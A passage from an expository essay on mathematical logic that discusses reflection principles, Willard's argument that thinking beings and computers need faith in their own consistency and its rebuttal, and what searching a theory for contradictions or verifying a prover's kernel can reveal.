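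But we have to recognize that the rule describes PA^ω, a theory we already trust, and not an inconsistent one, and that requires knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. The blog post *more gödel* quotes a related example from Torkel Franzén's 2005 guide to the incompleteness theorems. PA with Goldbach's conjecture as an extra axiom is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true, and Franzén knew of no way of "going outside the system" to see whether it is.

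Feferman showed in 1962 that if each stage adds a stronger reflection principle instead of a consistency statement, suitable sequences can prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Choosing a suitable sequence is again the hard part. Feferman described a reflection principle as expressing "a certain trust" in the axioms so far. A poorly chosen description of those axioms can lead a reasoner to extend that trust to an untrustworthy theory.

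### Willard's argument from motivation

Willard had another reason to think that reasoners need some belief in their own consistency. In the January 2014 version of his manuscript on self-justifying systems, Willard conjectured that people find the energy and willpower for long periods of thought only because they have an automatic, possibly unconscious, appreciation of their own consistency. Willard (2012), in *An Unusual Reflection Principle for Self Justifying Logics*, an earlier talk, had claimed that reflection principles explain how "Thinking Beings" motivate themselves. His argument seems to be this:

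1. Thinking takes time and effort, and people would not bother if they had no faith that their thinking was consistent.
2. People do bother, so they have some such faith.
3. Gödel's theorem rules out a full proof of their consistency, so the faith must be something weaker, perhaps like the consistency axiom in a self-justifying theory.
4. Computers that reason at length will need something similar.

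The first step is doubtful. Horsten's mathematician works in PA before she has considered whether it is consistent. She relies on PA being consistent, but people can rely on something without having a belief about it, as they do with the joists under a floor. Even known contradictions need not stop mathematicians from working. Willard quotes a 1925 lecture in which Hilbert called the paradoxes of set theory "intolerable", yet by then mathematicians had known about them for more than twenty years and had gone on proving theorems.

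People may need some confidence that their thinking will be worthwhile, but that is different from confidence that it is consistent. Brauer mentions "almost-consistent" theories, which contain contradictions whose proofs are too long for anyone to reach. Every argument a person could actually carry out in such a theory might be reliable. Most people would also admit that some of their many beliefs probably contradict each other, without concluding that thinking is pointless.

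Self-justifying theories are also a poor model of whatever faith people have. A mathematician's confidence extends to proofs that use any lemma and multiply any two numbers. Willard's theories can state their own consistency only because they restrict both. Horsten explains human confidence more simply. In his account, people trust ordinary arithmetic and can turn that trust into an explicit belief when they think about it.

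Even if people could not think without faith in their own consistency, that would be a practical reason for the faith, not evidence that it is true. A climber may need to believe that she can make a jump in order to make it, but needing the belief does not make it more likely to be true. Brauer raises the same objection to arguments that derive belief in consistency from the needs of mathematical practice.

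The case for computers is weaker still. A prover searches for proofs because it is programmed to, and today's provers do so without any axiom about their own consistency. A more sophisticated machine might decide how long to spend on a problem by estimating its chance of success. Its results on similar problems would be a much more useful basis for that estimate than a consistency axiom, which rules out contradictions but does not indicate whether the machine will find a proof. Willard is right that a reasoner has to rely on its own methods in some way, but this does not show that it needs a theorem or an axiom stating that they are consistent.

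### What a self-check can detect

A system that cannot establish its own consistency can still search for contradictions in its own theory. Suppose a user is 90 percent sure that a theory is consistent and runs a search that would have a 50 percent chance of finding a contradiction if there were one. If the search finds a correct proof of 0 = 1, the theory is inconsistent. If it finds nothing, the user's confidence should rise to about 95 percent, because out of 100 such theories, the 90 consistent ones would pass, along with 5 of the 10 inconsistent ones. By contrast, learning that the theory has an axiom asserting its own consistency should leave the user's confidence at 90 percent if consistent and inconsistent theories are equally likely to have one.

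A machine can also add Con(T) to its theory T and search the result for contradictions. This can expose faults that a search of T would miss. For example, if PA is consistent, no search will find a contradiction in U, but one is easy to find in U + Con(U).

Some false theories pass one round of this test and fail the next. One example is PA plus the axiom that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, adding the theory's consistency statement once causes no contradiction. But the resulting theory contains PA + Con(PA), so adding its own consistency statement contradicts the false axiom. Turing's sequences therefore give a series of increasingly strict tests. If PA is sound, it passes every finite round, but a machine can never finish checking even one of them.

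Checks can also reduce the number of things a user has to trust. Verifying a kernel does this for software, and Gentzen's proof does it for some of PA's induction axioms. But a check does this only if it does not depend on the part being checked, so a prover that verifies its own kernel still needs an independent checker or a careful human reader.
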